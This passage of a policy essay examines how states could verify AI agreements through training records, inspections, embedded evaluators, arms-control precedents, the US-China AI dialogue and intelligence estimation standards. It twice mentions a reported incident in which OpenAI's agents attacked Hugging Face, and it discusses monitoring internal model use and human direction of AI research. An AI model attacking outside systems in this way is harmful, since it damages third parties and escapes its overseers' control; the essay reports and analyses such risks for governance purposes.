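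4. If the repeated computation produces the next set of saved weights, the record of that stretch is accurate.

Such records could establish the training compute almost exactly. But a developer might keep honest records of one run while doing a second on other chips, so inspectors would have to account for every chip's time, perhaps by metering the power supply. Repeated computations also seldom match perfectly, because chips add numbers in slightly different orders and round differently. Inspectors would have to allow small discrepancies, which a skilled cheat might exploit.

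Developers could keep similar records of finished models in use, which would matter more for detecting an intelligence recursion. But an inspector would have to read some of the research to tell whether people were still directing it, and research is the material a company most wants to keep private.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Some use security features inside the chips, some use separate devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI without exposing much other information, but many of the tools still need to be built or thoroughly tested. Scher and Thiergart, whose estimates of hidden clusters appeared earlier, are also hopeful, because they think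 physical access can often make up for missing technology.

Even imperfect inspection could greatly reduce the doubt. Suppose inspectors examined the flagged run that was 22% likely to be dangerous, and that they would find evidence of danger in 90% of dangerous runs and mistakenly in 5% of harmless ones. If they found nothing, the probability would fall to about 3%. If they found something, it would rise to about 83%. For a government with a strike threshold of 20%, either result would turn a marginal decision into a fairly clear one. The 90% is optimistic, though, because inspectors who knew a run's full size and purpose could still misjudge what the model would be able to do.

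### Evaluators inside the developer

Answering that last question requires people who can test the model as it develops. Outside evaluators have usually received only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. Tests of a final version could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

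An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. For example, if a developer claimed that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, an evaluator could look for uses that the monitoring misses, which would be almost impossible from outside.

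Embedded evaluation now exists in an early, voluntary form. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls these groups credible partners but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, though he hopes they are a first step towards it.

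Anthropic and OpenAI have argued with their evaluators about what the public may read. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. Anthropic disputes part of this account. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The dispute will be hard to settle because the facts that show how dangerous a model is would often help a competitor too.

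Beijing learns little from these arrangements. Chinese analysts can read the published reports, including METR's useful findings on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. But Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it cannot share publicly, and a foreign government would need both to judge a run's size and purpose. China also cannot confirm that the evaluators saw everything. They examine companies that invited them in, so a secret government project would not appear in their reports. Even an evaluator who found that a model was under control could not promise how Washington would use it.

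American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese evaluators working inside DeepSeek. Mixed teams, or evaluators from a country that both governments trusted, would be more convincing, but they would have to see the secrets that Anthropic and OpenAI hesitate to let American evaluators publish.

### Why an innocent state may refuse

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, gives a general explanation for such refusals. An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the same monitoring can reveal a state's weaknesses and so make it easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can catch cheating without making the monitored state too vulnerable. For many weapons no such level exists, so states keep arming even when all of them would prefer limits.

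Iraq after 1991 is one of their examples. American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed buildings belonging to those services. Saddam had therefore been right to fear that inspectors would help his enemies find targets, although by then he had no stockpiles.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the argument to AI in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are mixed throughout the economy. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look so closely that they might expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe think nuclear technology is easier to control because it is used in only a small part of the economy and needs equipment that outsiders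 can observe.

MAIM makes inspection and disclosure riskier because it involves rivals threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. A registry that gives the location of every advanced chip is also a list of targets, and inspectors who learn how a data centre is cooled and who holds the keys have learned how to disable it.

Negotiators have found ways to reduce this conflict for other technologies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter a room. But logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre. The closest equivalent would be a sealed machine that checks the records and reports only whether they match the declaration. Both sides would have to be sure the machine did nothing else, which is difficult when each suspects the other's hardware.

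Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose members agree to make military AI distinguishable, for example by running it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. Such a cartel could help a government that feared AI weapons, but it would do much less for one that feared an accident, because a purely commercial company could start an intelligence recursion on civilian hardware without breaking the rules.

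### Threats, promises and the road to verification

Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would help overcome this reluctance. They argue that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that a state whose project is at risk has one, because inspections would let it prove that it has not crossed the line. The threat would also make an agreement enforceable, since wary rivals are unlikely to stop voluntarily unless they can detect a violation and end it. Over time, verification could supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of deterrence.

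This is plausible for a state that expects inspections to clear it and its rival to respect the result. A state that doubts either may respond to the same threat by hiding its project. Barnett and Scher add that a stable threat of sabotage requires projects secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but insecure enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. No one knows how to hold security at that level for long. Barnett and Scher treat how to move from mutual threats to a verified agreement as an open research question, and suggest that believable promises of non-aggression or a share in the benefits of AI might help.

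Nuclear arms control is a precedent for a more modest first step. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites or deliberately conceal missiles covered by their agreements. They accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites only in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A promise not to hide large data centres from satellites would impose little burden and expose few secrets, but it would not reveal what a training run is for or whether it is dangerous.

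Mazarr would drop the threat of sabotage altogether. He calls his alternative "Resilient Equilibrium", and it has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities.
- Each would improve its intelligence on the other's programmes and on accidents and misuse.
- The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to panic.
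- It would make its AI infrastructure and its society much harder to disrupt.

Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace came from each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so he thinks the more likely dangers are a series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. He argues that bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent these.

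Mazarr's strategy demands less of intelligence services, because misjudging a training run does not start a war. But if both countries follow it by hiding and dispersing their data centres to survive an attack, each will know less about the other, which will undermine the strategy's second part. He concedes that promises alone would not remove suspicion, because there is too little trust. If he is wrong that progress will be gradual, a government that had given up the threat of force would have few ways left to stop a rival's recursive self-improvement.

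In the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, Karl Mueller suggests that states begin with measures that do not conflict. For instance, a country that gets better at identifying who carried out a covert attack threatens nobody and is less likely to blame the wrong state.

### Contact between Washington and Beijing

At the end of September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet again by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". President Trump prefers this name for all AI, so the title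 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not mean that the governments have agreed to discuss systems far beyond human ability.

Neither text defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The second question is a practical one, since China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

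A government also has to know about an incident before it can report one. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Speed would be a problem, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official answering a call about the attack could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

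Chinese officials also appear to have considered incident reporting. 玉渊谭天, an account associated with China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the next talks between China and the US could define a "major risk" and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report one.

Contact continued in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi asked for cooperation on safety. The United States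 had just tightened its limits on AI chips, which China's account of the meeting did not mention (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

If both countries used the same tests, each could interpret the other's scores, though a score would not prove that anyone had run the test honestly. The incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither the tests nor the channel was designed to let a government ask about a training run in progress.

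Advance notice of the largest training runs could reduce the doubt. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range missile, so that neither mistakes a test for the start of a war. A similar agreement for AI would let a government explain a busy new data centre before its rival's analysts guessed at the reason. The government could lie, but satellites might expose a false statement about size, and the rival would then learn something about the government's intentions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same Straits Times article as Wu, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, but notices would require much less than such a treaty.

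### Better estimates inside intelligence services

A government can improve its own estimates without a rival's permission. After the Iraq failure, American intelligence agencies adopted common standards for analysis, now set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive gives words of probability a numerical range, so that "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. It also forbids analysts to state a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An estimate of a training run might look like this, with invented judgements:

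| Judgement | Probability | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP | Likely (55% to 80%) | Moderate, because the power supply is known but the duration is not | A source who knew the dates |
| It is for autonomous AI research | Unlikely (20% to 45%) | Low, because the evidence is one intercepted message | A second, independent source |
| The finished model will be dangerous | Very unlikely (5% to 20%) | Low, because nobody has seen any test results | Tests of an unfinished version |

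The last column would help a minister decide whether to wait, though it is not part of the directive. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in a 2018 paper on analytic confidence that analysts should tell leaders how far new information might move an estimate. A 15% estimate that next month's intelligence could raise to 60% calls for a different decision than a 15% estimate that is unlikely to change.

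Agencies should record disagreement about reasons as well as conclusions. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, a list of which agencies accepted each piece of evidence would have shown that the CIA and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Recorded dissent shows a leader how widely opinions vary, even if it may not change anyone's mind. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, President Obama heard estimates ranging from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the house, and decided to treat the odds as even.

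Independent technical review would address the CIA's mistake of declining to check the tubes against an Italian rocket. The reviewers would need to see the raw evidence and know enough about the sources to notice when two reports came from one person. Many of the best-qualified engineers could have a conflict of interest, because they work for companies that compete with the foreign project. Government scientists are a better choice where they have the skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested models from DeepSeek.

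AI analysts can also test their forecasts in a way that nuclear weapons analysts can't, because foreign companies release new models every few months. Before each release, an intelligence service could write down how much computation it thinks the model used and how well it will perform, then compare the forecast with the result. After a few dozen attempts, it would know how often its "very likely" judgements came true. This record would be a less reliable guide to secret projects, but a service that regularly misjudged released models would have little reason to trust its estimates of secret ones.
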